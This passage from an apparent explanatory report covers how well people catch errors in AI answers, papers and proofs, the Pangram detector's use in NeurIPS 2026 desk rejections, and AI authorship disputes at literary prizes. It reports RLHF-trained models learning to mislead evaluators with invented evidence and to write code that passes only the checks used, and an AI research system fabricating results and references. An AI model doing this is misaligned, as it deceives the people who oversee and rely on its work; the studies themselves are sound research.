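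The task favoured the fine-tuned model in one respect, because the model had been trained on everything the author had published and the task was to imitate that author. Contest entrants have to write a complete story in their own voice, which is a different skill. The models tested (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) are also too old to show how well current ones write. The finding that trained readers disliked AI prose written from instructions alone probably most needs repeating, since newer models may have lost some of the habits that made the older ones recognisable.

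*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports interviews with 21 writers who had made blind comparisons of this kind and then learned they had preferred AI text. Many said they could no longer confidently tell good AI writing from human writing, and some began to doubt their own expertise. Some came to value writing more for the process and intention behind it than for how good it sounded.

### Finding errors in AI answers

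An AI answer can contain errors that a reader has no time to check for, and training can make this worse. Many companies train models by rewarding answers that people like or that software predicts they would like. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how this training affected people's ability to spot mistakes. In one task, 35 freelancers read a model's argument for one of two answers to a question about a long passage, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In another, 10 students had 10 minutes to decide whether a program worked.

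People approved the trained models' work more often, although it was hardly more correct. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65% in one version of the reading task, and by 18 percentage points in the programming task. The trained models had learned to support wrong answers with invented or selective evidence, and to write programs that passed simple tests but failed harder ones.

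The training reward explains the programming result. The students usually tried only two or three simple tests on each program, so the researchers imitated them by rewarding the model for passing the two simplest tests available, and the model got better at passing those tests. Both models in the study had about 7 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so its percentages can't be applied to today's systems. The same problem could still arise wherever a model's training rewards work that passes a quick check.

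Experts also miss many errors in an AI system's judgements. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts rated teaching videos with help from an AI system, and the researchers had planted errors in some of its ratings. The experts caught 44% of these errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They seldom changed their own ratings, even when they noticed that the AI was wrong.

Knowledge of the subject offers some protection against AI errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong, while inexperienced ones fell from 80% to 20%. Experience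 therefore mattered mainly when the suggestions were wrong. Since the researchers made up the suggestions, this result does not depend on how old any model is, but a real product that was wrong 30% of the time might lose doctors' trust more quickly.

Doctors can do better at finding errors with a real system. In a 2026 trial, *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists reported clinically significant false statements in 6.5% of a model's responses. They usually noticed such statements when overseeing the model, and cardiologists working with the model made fewer errors overall. The 6.5% figure comes from the cardiologists' own reports, so it would not include any false statements they missed.

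### Finding errors in AI papers and proofs

*FARS* (2026) describes an AI system of the same name that wrote 166 short machine learning papers without human help. Its builders recruited 55 volunteers, mostly doctoral students and researchers, who reviewed 140 of the papers. The reviewers knew that AI had written them and were told to check the claims against the code, logs and raw results, which they had as well as the text.

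About 17% of the 282 reviews formally reported a breach of research integrity, and 44% described at least one such problem. Twenty-two reviews mentioned methods or comparisons that the system had made up, 21 mentioned fabricated results and 16 mentioned invented references. A reviewer with only the text could have caught the invented references, but would have struggled to discover that a reported number was not in the logs.

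The builders' study can't establish their claim that this kind of review reliably catches the most serious faults. Nobody planted errors or counted them independently, so the number that reviewers missed is unknown. For one paper, only one of three reviewers reported integrity problems in the code and data. The reviewers were stricter about quality than the workshop reviewers of Sakana AI's paper. None gave a paper more than 6 out of 10, and only 2 of the 95 papers with at least two reviews averaged 6, the usual threshold for acceptance.

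Mathematics is a useful comparison because a proof contains all its evidence. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, June 2026) reports how 30 mathematicians refereed 39 AI-written proofs. Four AI systems had attempted ten research problems whose solutions the contributors knew but had not published. Two or three specialists in the relevant field refereed each proof. At least one system solved seven of the problems with no more than minor errors.

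The referees often found that the AI proofs worked through routine steps in great detail but passed quickly over the hardest ones. Some proofs relied on "standard arguments" for a crucial step, or cited papers that did not contain the result they needed. A reader who checked only a few easy passages would overestimate the proof's quality. A later study, *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026), used 16 of the proofs to test checking software, counting 13 as flawed and 3 as correct. It treated the referees' findings as correct, so it cannot show what the referees missed.

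Reading a wrong proof takes experts' time even when they catch the mistake. The scoring for First Proof's third batch, released in October 2026, took this into account. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a wrong solution could receive a negative score, while a blank one received zero.

Experts can also see errors that are not there. In August 2026, OpenAI announced ten AI-made mathematical results with computer-checked formal versions. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examined 18 assessments of these results and found no confirmed error in a main result. One assessment had reported a serious mistake, but the objection was later withdrawn. Software that extracted text from the PDF had dropped a bar above a symbol, which reversed the meaning of a formula. For another result, one reviewer asked for minor revisions and a second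 asked for major ones, because the proof was too compressed to check fully.

Faulty test questions and grading can also mislead researchers by making correct AI answers look wrong. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts re-examined 152 apparent failures by AI models on three sets of physics questions. They traced 148 to faulty questions or grading and four to the models. A study of how well people find AI errors needs a more reliable answer key.

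Errors in strong AI work can also be easy to miss. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that OSVerify, an AI checking tool, found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven preprints released by OpenAI. OpenAI's internal review had missed all of these mistakes, which outside experts confirmed. The mistakes were in the arguments, and the main conclusions survived after corrections.

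## Text detectors and the rejections at NeurIPS 2026

In June 2026 the organisers of one track at NeurIPS, the machine learning conference, rejected 178 papers before review, mainly because Pangram had classified their text as AI-written. They asked for evidence of how another 123 papers had been written. Pangram is a commercial AI-text detector with many users in publishing. Whether the rejections were fair depends partly on how Pangram reaches its scores and how often it flags human work.

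### How Pangram scores a document

Some detectors use a language model to measure how predictable each word in a text is, because AI text tends to be more predictable than human text. But people also write predictable prose, especially in a second language. In 2023 Liang and colleagues tried seven detectors on essays Chinese students had written for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. One detector flagged nearly 98% of them, according to *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025).

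Pangram is a classifier trained on many texts labelled as human-written or AI-written. It learned patterns that separate the two, but nobody can easily say which patterns it uses. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) points out that a plagiarism checker can show the passage an author copied, while a detector returns only a label and a probability. An accused author therefore has no specific evidence to rebut.

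The chairs of the NeurIPS track explained the scoring in *AI-Generated Papers in the NeurIPS 2026 Position Paper Track* (NeurIPS, 2026):

1. Pangram splits the document into stretches of text called windows, which by default are about 250 to 350 words long.
2. For each window, it estimates the probability that the window contains AI-generated text.
3. It flags the window if that probability is above 0.75.
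4. The document's score is the percentage of windows that it flagged.

A 6,000-word paper, for example, has about 20 windows of 300 words. If 15 of them score above 0.75, the paper scores 75%. A window at 0.76 counts as much as one at 0.99, and a window at 0.74 does not count at all. The paper's score is therefore neither the probability that AI wrote it nor the share of its words that AI wrote.

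A score of 100% means that Pangram flagged every window, but a flagged window may also contain human sentences. If AI wrote 100 words in every 300-word window, and that was enough for Pangram to flag them all, the paper would score 100% even though a person had written two-thirds of it.

The result can also depend on the text around a passage. In July 2026 the writer Freddie deBoer, in *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, described a 300-word passage that scored 100% AI on its own, though the 5,000-word essay containing it scored 100% human. The detector may have split the passage between two windows, leaving too little in either to trigger a flag. In dozens of trials that mixed human and AI writing, deBoer never got a score between 0 and 100%.

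### The rule and the first scan

A position paper argues for a view instead of mainly reporting new results. For 2026, the chairs of the NeurIPS position paper track required submissions to be "substantially written by human authors". This rule was stricter than the main conference's. Authors could use AI in their research, but could use it in writing only for copy-editing and similarly minor changes. They also had to state how they had used AI and attest that they had followed the rule.

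The chairs argued that AI adds little to this kind of writing and that AI text can differ from what its authors meant. Authors who submit such text leave reviewers to check it. The chairs accepted that a careful author might verify every line, but reviewers would have only the author's word for it.

Pangram gave 273 of the 969 submissions (28.2%) a score of 100%. The chairs found this surprisingly high and compared it with results for other papers. FAccT is a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. None of 159 papers it accepted in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, scored at least 50%, and only 1% of 204 FAccT papers from 2025 did. In the 2026 NeurIPS track, 70.5% of submissions scored at least 50%.

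False positives alone are very unlikely to explain such a large difference. Finding no errors in a test of 159 papers is compatible with an error rate of up to about 1.9%. At that rate, if humans had written all 969 papers, about 18 would have scored 50% or more, but over 680 did.

The comparison is weaker evidence that Pangram works on position papers. NeurIPS opened its position paper track in 2025, so the track had no papers from before ChatGPT. The chairs used FAccT papers because many of them resemble position papers in style and content, but the FAccT papers had passed review and the NeurIPS ones had not. Papers from 2022 also cannot show how Pangram classifies writing by people whose style has changed since then because they read so much AI prose.

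### What changed with smaller windows

The chairs worried that Pangram's default setting might overstate AI use, because a 300-word window can contain a little AI text and a lot of human text. They reran Pangram on the same papers with windows of about 100 words, and the share of papers scoring at least 90% fell from 42.7% to 12.7%.

| Window size | Scored at least 50% | Scored at least 90% | Scored 100% |
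|---|---|---|---|
| About 250 to 350 words | 70.5% | 42.7% | 28.2% |
| About 100 words | 62.3% | 12.7% | 2.2% |

A short window gives the detector less text to analyze, so it also misses more AI writing. The fall therefore does not mean that Pangram had wrongly accused the other 30% of authors. The chairs tested this on ten "position papers" written by ChatGPT. With default windows, all ten scored 100%. With 100-word windows, the average score was 91%, and only seven papers reached 90%. With 50-word windows, the average was 61.8%, and no paper reached 90%.

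However, with 100-word windows, about 70% of the submissions that had scored at least 90% fell below that threshold, compared with three of the ten ChatGPT papers. Many submissions may therefore have mixed human and AI writing within each default window. Ten papers are too few to be sure, and other AI models or heavier editing could also explain the difference.

The share of papers scoring at least 50% hardly changed, so the finding that AI text was common in the track does not depend much on window size. But an individual paper could pass or fail a 90% threshold depending on window size, a setting its authors knew nothing about.

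The chairs chose 100-word windows and tested whether permitted editing would trigger a flag. They took one 100-word passage from each of ten FAccT papers from 2022 and had GPT-5.5 edit or rewrite the passages in various ways. Pangram flagged none of the passages edited in permitted ways, such as proofreading and light copy-editing, but it flagged those produced in clearly forbidden ways, such as having AI write a passage from a one-sentence plan. When AI completed a passage that a person had begun, Pangram never flagged it if AI had written 20% or less.

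These results support the chairs' use of high scores, but ten passages per test are too few to rule out a fairly common error. Even if Pangram wrongly flagged a quarter of permitted edits, it would have about a 6% chance of making no mistakes on ten. The chairs also listed translation and heavy line editing as borderline uses. Authors who write in a second language may need both, but the chairs' written summary gives no separate result for these uses.

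### The rejections and the requests for evidence

The chairs combined the scores with what authors had declared and with their other submissions.

| Pangram score | Further condition | Outcome | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 90% | None | Rejected, no ordinary appeal | 77 |
| At least 80% | An author had submitted several papers alone, at least one of them above this threshold, or an author had another desk rejection | Rejected, no ordinary appeal | 79 |
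| At least 50% | Authors declared that they had not used AI, or declared nothing | Rejected, no ordinary appeal | 22 |
| 80% to below 90% | None | Asked for evidence | 123 |

The first three groups make up the 178 rejections, or 18.4% of submissions. The last group's 123 papers make up 12.7%. The same percentage of submissions scored at least 90% with 100-word windows, but that is a different group, because every paper in the last group scored below 90%.

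An 18% rejection rate before review was not unusual for the track. In its first year, the organisers desk-rejected 140 of 657 papers (21%), according to *Updates from the NeurIPS 2025 Position Paper Track* (NeurIPS, 2025). People checked each paper twice, without using AI to screen them.

The 2026 thresholds were also lenient toward authors who admitted using AI. They could have half the paper flagged and still get a review, which was not possible for authors who denied it. About 600 papers scored at least 50% with 100-word windows, so roughly 300 of them went on without a rejection or a request for evidence.

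The lack of an ordinary appeal is hardest to defend for the 79 papers in the second group. Many of their authors might have been able to give evidence if the chairs had judged each paper separately. Another rejected paper by the same author is weak confirmation when both rejections relied on Pangram, because the detector could make the same mistake twice if the author's natural style resembles AI prose.

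In response to the general objection, the chairs said they had set high thresholds to avoid false positives. They conceded that responsible and irresponsible users of AI are often impossible to tell apart, but thought it wrong for the research community to bear the burden of making finer distinctions. They thought authors who use AI extensively should keep a record of how they used it.

The deadline for submitting such a record for the 123 papers was 15 June. The chairs asked for a link to an online version of each paper with its editing history, in which the authors had to identify three stages: a draft from before the use of AI, the version just after the heaviest AI editing, and the paper as submitted. The authors also had to show that AI had added no new substance and that people had checked its changes. The chairs said they might consider other evidence if authors could justify it.

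This procedure could clear an author who had worked in an online editor and saved every change. It would be hard for an honest author who had written offline and overwritten old drafts, and the policy the chairs quote included no instruction to keep them. The chairs announced the procedure before the deadline, so their announcement does not record how many authors sent evidence or how many kept their papers.

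The 178 rejected papers count as established cases, although the main evidence was a statistical score. The other 123 were still alleged cases when the chairs made their announcement.

### Text written by AI and ideas supplied by AI

Even an error-free detector could not identify who came up with an argument. In *When is detecting AI-generated text worthwhile?*, a blogger who signs as Jessica illustrates this with three types of author. Type A authors have their own ideas and do much of the writing. Type B authors let AI do much of the thinking and writing. Type C authors have their own ideas but get AI to write them up.

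Pangram would flag papers by type B and type C authors about equally often, and papers by type A authors almost never. The probability that a flagged paper came from a type B author is about *p*<sub>B</sub> / (*p*<sub>B</sub> + *p*<sub>C</sub>), where *p*<sub>B</sub> and *p*<sub>C</sub> are the shares of type B and type C among all authors. If 40% of authors are type B and 20% are type C, the probability is two-thirds.

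If rejecting an acceptable paper is twice as bad as accepting an unacceptable one, rejecting on a flag alone makes sense only when the probability that the author is type B is above two-thirds. Here it is exactly two-thirds. If type C authors make up 25% instead, with correspondingly fewer type A authors, the probability falls to 62% and the conference should look for more evidence.

Jessica admits that the shares are guesses, but the model clarifies the disagreement. Both B and C had broken the NeurIPS policy, so the chairs could enforce it without telling them apart. Keeping out badly thought-out papers would require telling them apart. The chairs answered that reviewers can't do this either, and that type C authors could avoid the problem by writing the final text themselves.

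### Independent tests of Pangram

The chairs relied partly on earlier audits that put Pangram's false positive rate below 0.1%. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025), a well-known independent test by two University of Chicago economists, compared three commercial detectors and one open-source one on human and AI texts of different kinds and lengths. Pangram's false positive and false negative rates were both close to zero. It was the only detector that could keep false positives to 0.5% or less without missing much more AI text.

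Other researchers have tested Pangram on texts old enough that humans almost certainly wrote them. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, found that it flagged none of 306 research abstracts from 2013 to 2015. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, found that a newer version, Pangram 4, flagged 2 of 20,100 web pages from before 2022. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram made no errors on 200 human-written texts from a standard benchmark.

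The company also ran a larger test of its own, on 25,996 student essays. It reported no false positives in any group, including pupils still learning English, a result Emily Bender quotes in *Pangram is not an oracle* (2026). Bender, a critic of the detector, notes that a perfect result often means a test is flawed, for example because the developers had already trained the software on the same texts.

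The number of texts limits what each test can establish. The last column gives the highest error rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence. When a detector makes no errors on *n* texts, this is about 3/*n*.

| Human texts | Number | Wrongly flagged | Error rate could be as high as |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAccT papers from 2022 (NeurIPS chairs) | 159 | 0 | 1.9% |
| Benchmark texts (*Synthetic Sources?*) | 200 | 0 | 1.5% |
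| Abstracts from 2013 to 2015 (Karr and colleagues) | 306 | 0 | 1.0% |
| Web pages from before 2022 (Visokay and colleagues) | 20,100 | 2 | 0.03% |
| Student essays (Pangram's own test) | 25,996 | 0 | 0.01% |

Only the last two tests are large enough to give much evidence about a rate as low as the 1 in 10,000 that the company claims. Neither used academic papers or literary fiction, and both used a newer version of Pangram than NeurIPS did. Old texts are the easiest to prove human, but Pangram's developers are more likely to have used them in training. VeryFinePrint (2026) raises this worry about memorisation in *Scanning for Pangram errors*, after finding that Pangram flagged no web fiction from before ChatGPT.

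The evidence on how often the best commercial detectors wrongly flag non-native writers is more reassuring than it was in 2023, although much of it does not concern Pangram. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) examined 7,462 applications to an American master's programme. GPTZero, a rival of Pangram, flagged almost no essays from the three years before ChatGPT could have had much effect. The researchers found no sign that false positives were more common among international applicants or those who had taken an English test.

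Free detectors can still be very unreliable. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 of them on manuscripts that non-native researchers had sent to a professional editing service. False positive rates on manuscripts from 2018 to 2022 ranged from 0% to 100%, which is a clear reason not to treat all detectors alike. Human editing raised the rate from 25% to 32% for one detector and lowered it from 17% to 8% for another. One of the paper's researchers works for the editing company, and the study did not include Pangram.

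### Edited and disguised text

Pangram's main weakness in the newer tests is human text that AI has edited. Karr and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Flash to improve the prose of the old abstracts and make it sound more human. Pangram flagged 64% of the edited abstracts, and 80% of abstracts from 2023 to 2025 that were edited the same way.

This seems to contradict the NeurIPS chairs' test, in which Pangram flagged no permitted edits. The most likely reason is a difference in how much the models rewrote. The chairs asked for narrow corrections or sentence-level polish, while Karr and colleagues requested at least some changes and did not limit the model to grammar. The studies also used different models and kinds of text. An author who asks a chatbot to "improve" a paragraph might honestly consider the result copy-editing, but Pangram could well flag it.

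Pangram also flagged 15% of the unedited abstracts from 2023 to 2025, with rates from 2% in chemistry to 27% in theology. Most of these probably involved AI use, since Pangram flagged none of the older abstracts in any of the four fields, but the researchers had no way to check which were false positives.

Karr and colleagues ran the AI-written and AI-edited abstracts through Undetectable AI, a "humanizer" that rewrites text to fool detectors, and more than 96% then passed as human. A year earlier, Jabarian and Imas had found Pangram robust to a different humanizer, StealthGPT, so whether a humanizer works probably depends on the tool and version. Karr and colleagues did not check whether the rewritten abstracts still made scientific sense.

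A detector may thus flag an honest author who used AI to polish the text and miss a dishonest one who bought a humanizer. According to Chicago Booth's *Digital inkpot*, the Chicago researchers recommend regular audits because detectors and humanizers keep changing.

### How many human authors a detector would flag

The expected number of false positives is the number of human-written texts multiplied by the error rate. Suppose 700 of the NeurIPS papers complied with the rule, roughly the number that did not score 100% in the first scan. The expected number of false positives would be 0.07 at an error rate of 1 in 10,000 and 7 at a rate of 1 in 100. For a prize with 7,800 human entries, about the size of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize, the same rates would give 0.78 and 78.

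| Human texts tested | Expected false positives at 1 in 10,000 | Chance of at least one | Expected false positives at 1 in 100 | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 shortlisted stories | 0.0025 | 0.25% | 0.25 | 22% |
| 700 papers | 0.07 | 7% | 7 | 99.9% |
| 7,800 entries | 0.78 | 54% | 78 | Almost 100% |

Even a very good detector would therefore have about a 50% chance of flagging at least one innocent writer if a large prize scanned every entry. Scanning only the shortlist greatly reduces this risk. These estimates assume that errors are independent, but real errors may cluster among people who write similarly.

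The claimed error rate of 1 in 10,000 is the chance that Pangram will flag a text that a person wrote. VeryFinePrint wrongly explains it as the chance that a person wrote a text that Pangram has flagged. The two probabilities differ most when AI work is rare.

Suppose AI wrote 78 of the prize's 7,800 entries and the detector flags 90% of them, or about 70. If it also flags 1 in 10,000 human entries, that adds 0.77 of the 7,722 human entries on average, and about 1 flag in 90 would be wrong. If it flags 1 in 100, that adds about 77, and more than half of the flags would be wrong.

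AI text was much more common in the NeurIPS track, so a smaller share of the flags there would be wrong. If Pangram wrongly flagged 7 human papers and all 7 were among the 301 that the chairs acted on, they would make up about 2% of that group. That is strong evidence about the group, but it would not help anyone whose paper was wrongly flagged to prove it.

### The Singapore poetry contest

The organisers of the 2024 Singapore contest for migrant poets had less evidence for recalling all eight winners because of three poems. According to *Award-Winning AI Literature*, they used detectors from Scribbr and QuillBot, two companies that sell writing tools.

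Jabarian and Imas did not test these detectors, so Pangram's results are not evidence that they are accurate. Poems are also difficult for detectors. After the 2023 TOEFL study, the detection company Turnitin reported that its software treated native and non-native writers differently only on texts of under 300 words, and many poems are shorter than that. A contest for migrant writers is likely to attract many people who write in a second language, so it combines two conditions in which detectors have done badly.

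If a detector wrongly flagged 1% of such poems, the chance of at least one false positive among eight human winners would be about 8%. If it wrongly flagged 10%, the chance would be 57%. The tools' actual false positive rate on these poems is unknown. The organisers did not rely on software alone, so the finding may still be right. But when they recalled the full list, five poets whose work they had not called AI-generated also lost their announced wins.

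## Drafts, file data and interviews in literary prize disputes

Prize organisers can seldom settle a complaint about AI by rereading the story. In 2026 the organisers of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize and the Caine Prize for African Writing instead asked for process evidence (the drafts, notes, file data and interviews that show how a work was written). Both cleared their winners. That year, file data also helped persuade a Quebec publisher that one of its novelists had used AI.

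### What drafts and files can show

A Word document usually records which account created it, when, how often someone saved it and how long it was open. Online editors such as Google Docs also keep earlier versions. A writer who works on a story for weeks tends to leave false starts, cut scenes and changed endings. Someone who gets a finished story from a chatbot has no such drafts and would have to make them up.

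Making one up is possible, and an honest writer may have little to show. Each kind of evidence therefore has weaknesses in both directions.

| Evidence | What it supports | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Successive drafts | The text developed in stages | A model can write rough drafts too, and many writers overwrite theirs |
| File dates | The file existed by a certain day | Users can change a computer's clock, and copying a file can give it a new date |
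| Editing time | Someone had the document open for hours | The counter can run while nobody types, and a new file starts from zero |
| Messages to friends or editors | The writer was discussing the work at the time | Discussing a story does not show who wrote its sentences |
| Interview | The writer knows the work and can explain choices in it | A person who edited AI text closely can explain it too, and a nervous author may do badly |
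| AI marks in a file | AI software handled something in the file | The software may have supplied research notes and not the prose |

Records that other people hold are the most convincing, because the writer cannot easily change them later. An email in an editor's inbox is better evidence of a draft's date than the draft itself.

Interviews test whether the writer understands the work. In Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* (2026), Jarrel de Matas, who teaches health humanities at the University of Texas Medical Branch, described judging case reports that young doctors had to present in person. Some spoke less well than their reports had led him to expect. *The serpent in the code* concludes that people who can defend a work articulately probably wrote it. That is a reasonable rule for doctors explaining a case, but a novelist may not know why they wrote a sentence the way they did.

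A review of drafts can clear writers who used AI and fail writers who didn't. Suppose 100 writers are accused and 50 of them used AI. Suppose also that 45 of the 50 honest writers have convincing drafts and 10 of the 50 AI users fake them. If the organizers cleared everyone with convincing drafts, they would clear 55 people, 10 of them wrongly, and fail 5 honest writers. Nobody knows the real rates. Measuring them would take an experiment in which some writers fake their drafts and examiners try to identify the fakes.

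### The Commonwealth Short Story Prize

The Commonwealth prize is for unpublished fiction and is free to enter. The Free Press (2026) reported that in 2026 a team of readers, and then five judges under the English novelist Louise Doughty, narrowed 7,806 entries to five regional winners. At least seven people read each winning story, according to Farook, the director-general of the Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize.

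Seven readings are a better check on a story's quality than on its origin, because all seven readers see the same finished text and are asked to judge it as fiction. Exam markers at the University of Reading, who were also judging quality, flagged only 6% of AI scripts. If each of seven readers independently had a 6% chance of noticing a given AI story, the chance that at least one would notice it would be about 35% (1 − 0.94⁷). Literary readers may be better than exam markers at spotting AI work, but readers with similar tastes would also tend to miss the same things.

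The literary magazine *Granta* published the five stories in mid-May. On 18 May Ethan Mollick, a University of Pennsylvania professor who specialises in innovation and AI, wrote on Bluesky that the Caribbean winner, "The Serpent in the Grove" by Jamir Nazir of Trinidad, looked entirely AI-generated. The foundation later cleared Nazir. Other readers pointed to the story's "not this, but that" constructions and its dashes. Global Voices counted about 28 dashes in 3,385 words. Chatbots are known for both habits, but they learned them from human writers.

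*Write Me a Commonwealth Story* (Kejera, 2026) reports that every winning story since 2012 was then submitted to Pangram, the commercial detector that NeurIPS also used, without the writers' express permission. Pangram flagged at least some AI use in Nazir's story and in stories by two other writers. *Granta* put Nazir's story through the chatbot Claude, which answered that it was "almost certainly not produced unaided by a human". This answer added little evidence, since Claude is a general-purpose model and *Granta* had no error rate for it on such a task. Sigrid Rausing, the magazine's publisher, said the judges might have rewarded a case of AI plagiarism, but that "perhaps we never will know".

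On 19 May, Farook (2026) gave the foundation's first response in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize*. Farook said the prize did not use detectors because they make mistakes and because putting unpublished work into them would raise problems of consent and ownership. Writers, unlike software, could also explain how a story came about, and all the shortlisted writers had stated that they had not used AI. According to Farook, the prize would have to rely on trust until there was a reliable method that suited unpublished fiction.

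The consent objection is reasonable for 7,806 manuscripts but weaker for five stories that *Granta* had already published, and a prize can address it by asking entrants for permission. Although the foundation had conceded by June that detectors could be useful indicators, if not conclusive on their own, it still used none in its investigation.

The investigation took about a month. The foundation talked to all five regional winners about their creative process, examined their working drafts, time-stamped documents and notes, and consulted the judges. On 22 June it announced it was satisfied that the winners had not used AI to write their stories, and it kept all five winners.

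The foundation was not a neutral investigator. On 19 May, before the review, it said it had confirmed the writers' statements. Three days later it stressed its duty of care towards them, since many finalists were early in their careers and unused to such attention. Its June statement describes the evidence only in general terms and mentions no outside examiner. The finding could still be right, but an independent examiner would have made it more persuasive to people who already doubted the prize.

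Nazir won the overall prize on 30 June, as Scroll.in's *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize* (2026) reported. Doughty called the story original, poetic and deeply moving, according to Repeating Islands' *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize following AI review* (2026).

Nazir has always said the story is his own. He told the *Observer* that chronic health conditions make long typing sessions impossible, so he dictates to speech-to-text software and edits very little by keyboard. Dictated text can appear in long stretches with few corrections, much like pasted text, so an examiner looking for hours of typing could easily misread an honest writer's document. On LinkedIn, Nazir also argued that detectors produce false positives on highly polished human prose.

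Some writers disliked the story despite the clearance. Marlon James, a Jamaican winner of the Booker Prize, set the question of AI aside and mocked the line "The girl smiled like sunrise over a sink". His complaint is about the line's quality and applies equally whoever wrote it. Kevin Jared Hosein, the Caribbean regional winner in 2015, found the metaphors purposeless. He also doubted Nazir's honesty, because Nazir had admitted using AI to modify the headshot he gave the prize. That admission is poor evidence about the story, since many people would retouch a portrait with AI but not use it to write their fiction.

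*Granta* ended a partnership that began in 2012. ITWeb Africa's *AI authorship ends Granta's partnership with Commonwealth short story* attributes the split to the allegations. But *Literary prizes are for writers, not machines* (Dancey-Downs, 2026) reports that the magazine decided more generally to stop entering publishing partnerships in which it had no editorial control. The withdrawal was therefore not a finding against Nazir.

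### The Caine Prize

Publishers enter stories for the Caine Prize, so an editor has usually accepted the winning story before the jury reads it. In October 2026 the $10,000 prize went to the Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Kundizeza for "The Blue Fighter", published in *The Shallow Tales Review*. Vauhini Vara then reported in *The Atlantic* that Pangram had classified the whole story as AI-generated except an excerpt from another author's poem. The prize opened a review on 11 October and cleared Kundizeza a month later.

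Kundizeza denied the allegation from the start. In ABC News' *Zimbabwe's Caine Prize winner rejects claim he used AI* (2026), he said the story drew on his own life and had gone through normal editing. He also rejected the suggestion that it was too different from his earlier work, saying that writers do not work from a fixed template and can improve substantially in five years or more.

His reply also applies to stylometry, which some critics have proposed for such disputes. It measures how often a writer uses common words such as "the" and "of", then compares the pattern with other texts. James O'Sullivan, whom Global Voices quotes on the Nazir case, suggested that it could help. Stylometry requires a good sample of the writer's earlier work, which a newcomer may not have. A mismatch could also mean that the writer had changed genre, been heavily edited or improved.

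The prize announced its decision on 11 November, in a statement on Caine Prize's *Press* page. Its interim director, Susi Owusu, had led the review, which included interviews with Kundizeza, the judges and the magazine. An independent digital forensic investigator had analysed the file data of his drafts. The review found:

- four Word documents that Kundizeza had created as drafts before submitting the story, representing "up to 27 hours" of writing and editing
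- a process that began with ideas in April 2025 and ended that June, after considerable communication with the poet who had inspired the story
- documents from both the author and the publisher that showed the story developing over time
- no evidence that generative AI had produced it.

The magazine's records and the contact with the poet are probably more valuable evidence than the 27 hours, because other people can confirm them. They also date from more than a year before the accusation, when Kundizeza had no obvious reason to prepare a defence. The 27 hours presumably come from Word's editing counter, which would explain the "up to", since the counter gives the maximum possible writing time.

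The Caine Prize worded its finding more cautiously than the Commonwealth Foundation did, saying it found no evidence that AI was used, while the Foundation was satisfied that it was not. Even a skilled investigator might find nothing in a file if someone had typed in text from another screen. But the Caine review used an outside specialist and told the public more about what it had found. Mutsaka (2026) reported in *Caine Prize clears Zimbabwean author of AI writing allegations* that Kundizeza said he was relieved but that the allegations had been unnecessary.

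The prize changed its rules for 2027 at the same time. Publishers must make an AI declaration for every story they enter, and shortlisted writers must make one too. Judges get guidance on how to assess and raise concerns, and the prize will publish the process for handling future ones. Entangled Text's *Caine Prize opens 2027 entries with an AI ban* (2026), a news item from a company that sells AI writing software, gives more detail of the policy:

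- AI-generated text is ineligible, even if a person has edited or rewritten it.
- AI-translated stories are also ineligible.
- Writers may use grammar and spelling tools.
- The prize needs the writer's consent before it puts a story through a detector.

The consent rule addresses the objection that the Commonwealth Foundation raised in May, and still allows the use of a detector when a writer wants one. But it applies only to the prize, so once a magazine has published a story, any journalist or reader can paste it into Pangram, as happened in both 2026 disputes. The prize's organizers will also have to decide what, if anything, to infer when a writer refuses consent.

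Allowing grammar tools could also cause trouble, because some now rewrite whole sentences. Pangram often flags human prose that AI has polished, so a writer could follow the rules as they understood them and still get a high score. The Brooklyn Caribbean Literary Festival set a stricter rule for its 2026 story contest, banning tools that use language models even for editing or summarising. That rule is clearer, but writers may struggle to tell which features of an ordinary word processor use a language model.

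The Commonwealth Foundation has said that improving its checks is an immediate priority, and it has begun talks with other organisations about when prizes should use detectors. For published books, Britain's Society of Authors launched a "Human Authored" logo in March 2026, which writers can use to declare that a machine did not write their work. Like the Caine declarations, the logo relies on the writer's word. Such declarations can't show whether a writer is lying, but they prevent writers from using unclear rules as an excuse.

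### Thélyson Orélien and the Prix du Roman Fnac

A jury of 800 chooses the winner of the Prix du Roman Fnac, a French prize run by a chain of book and electronics shops. Half the jurors are booksellers and half are readers in the chain's membership scheme, according to Actu Alt Plus' *800 jurés du prix du roman Fnac 2026* (2026). In September 2026 they chose *C'était ça ou mourir* ("It was that or die") by the Haitian-Canadian writer Thélyson Orélien, which had already sold almost 32,000 copies. Boréal publishes the novel in Quebec and Grasset publishes it in France.

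The accusation came on the day of the award. It began with an anonymous account on X called "Balance ton Claude" (roughly "Denounce your Claude"), according to Yaktu's *Le Goncourt retire « C'était ça ou mourir » de sa sélection* (2026). The AI detector Pangram then rated several passages as 100% AI, according to Baba Aissa's *Le roman phénomène de la rentrée littéraire* (2026). Pangram's developer said he had no doubt that the text contained AI writing, but acknowledged that statistical analysis always leaves some uncertainty.

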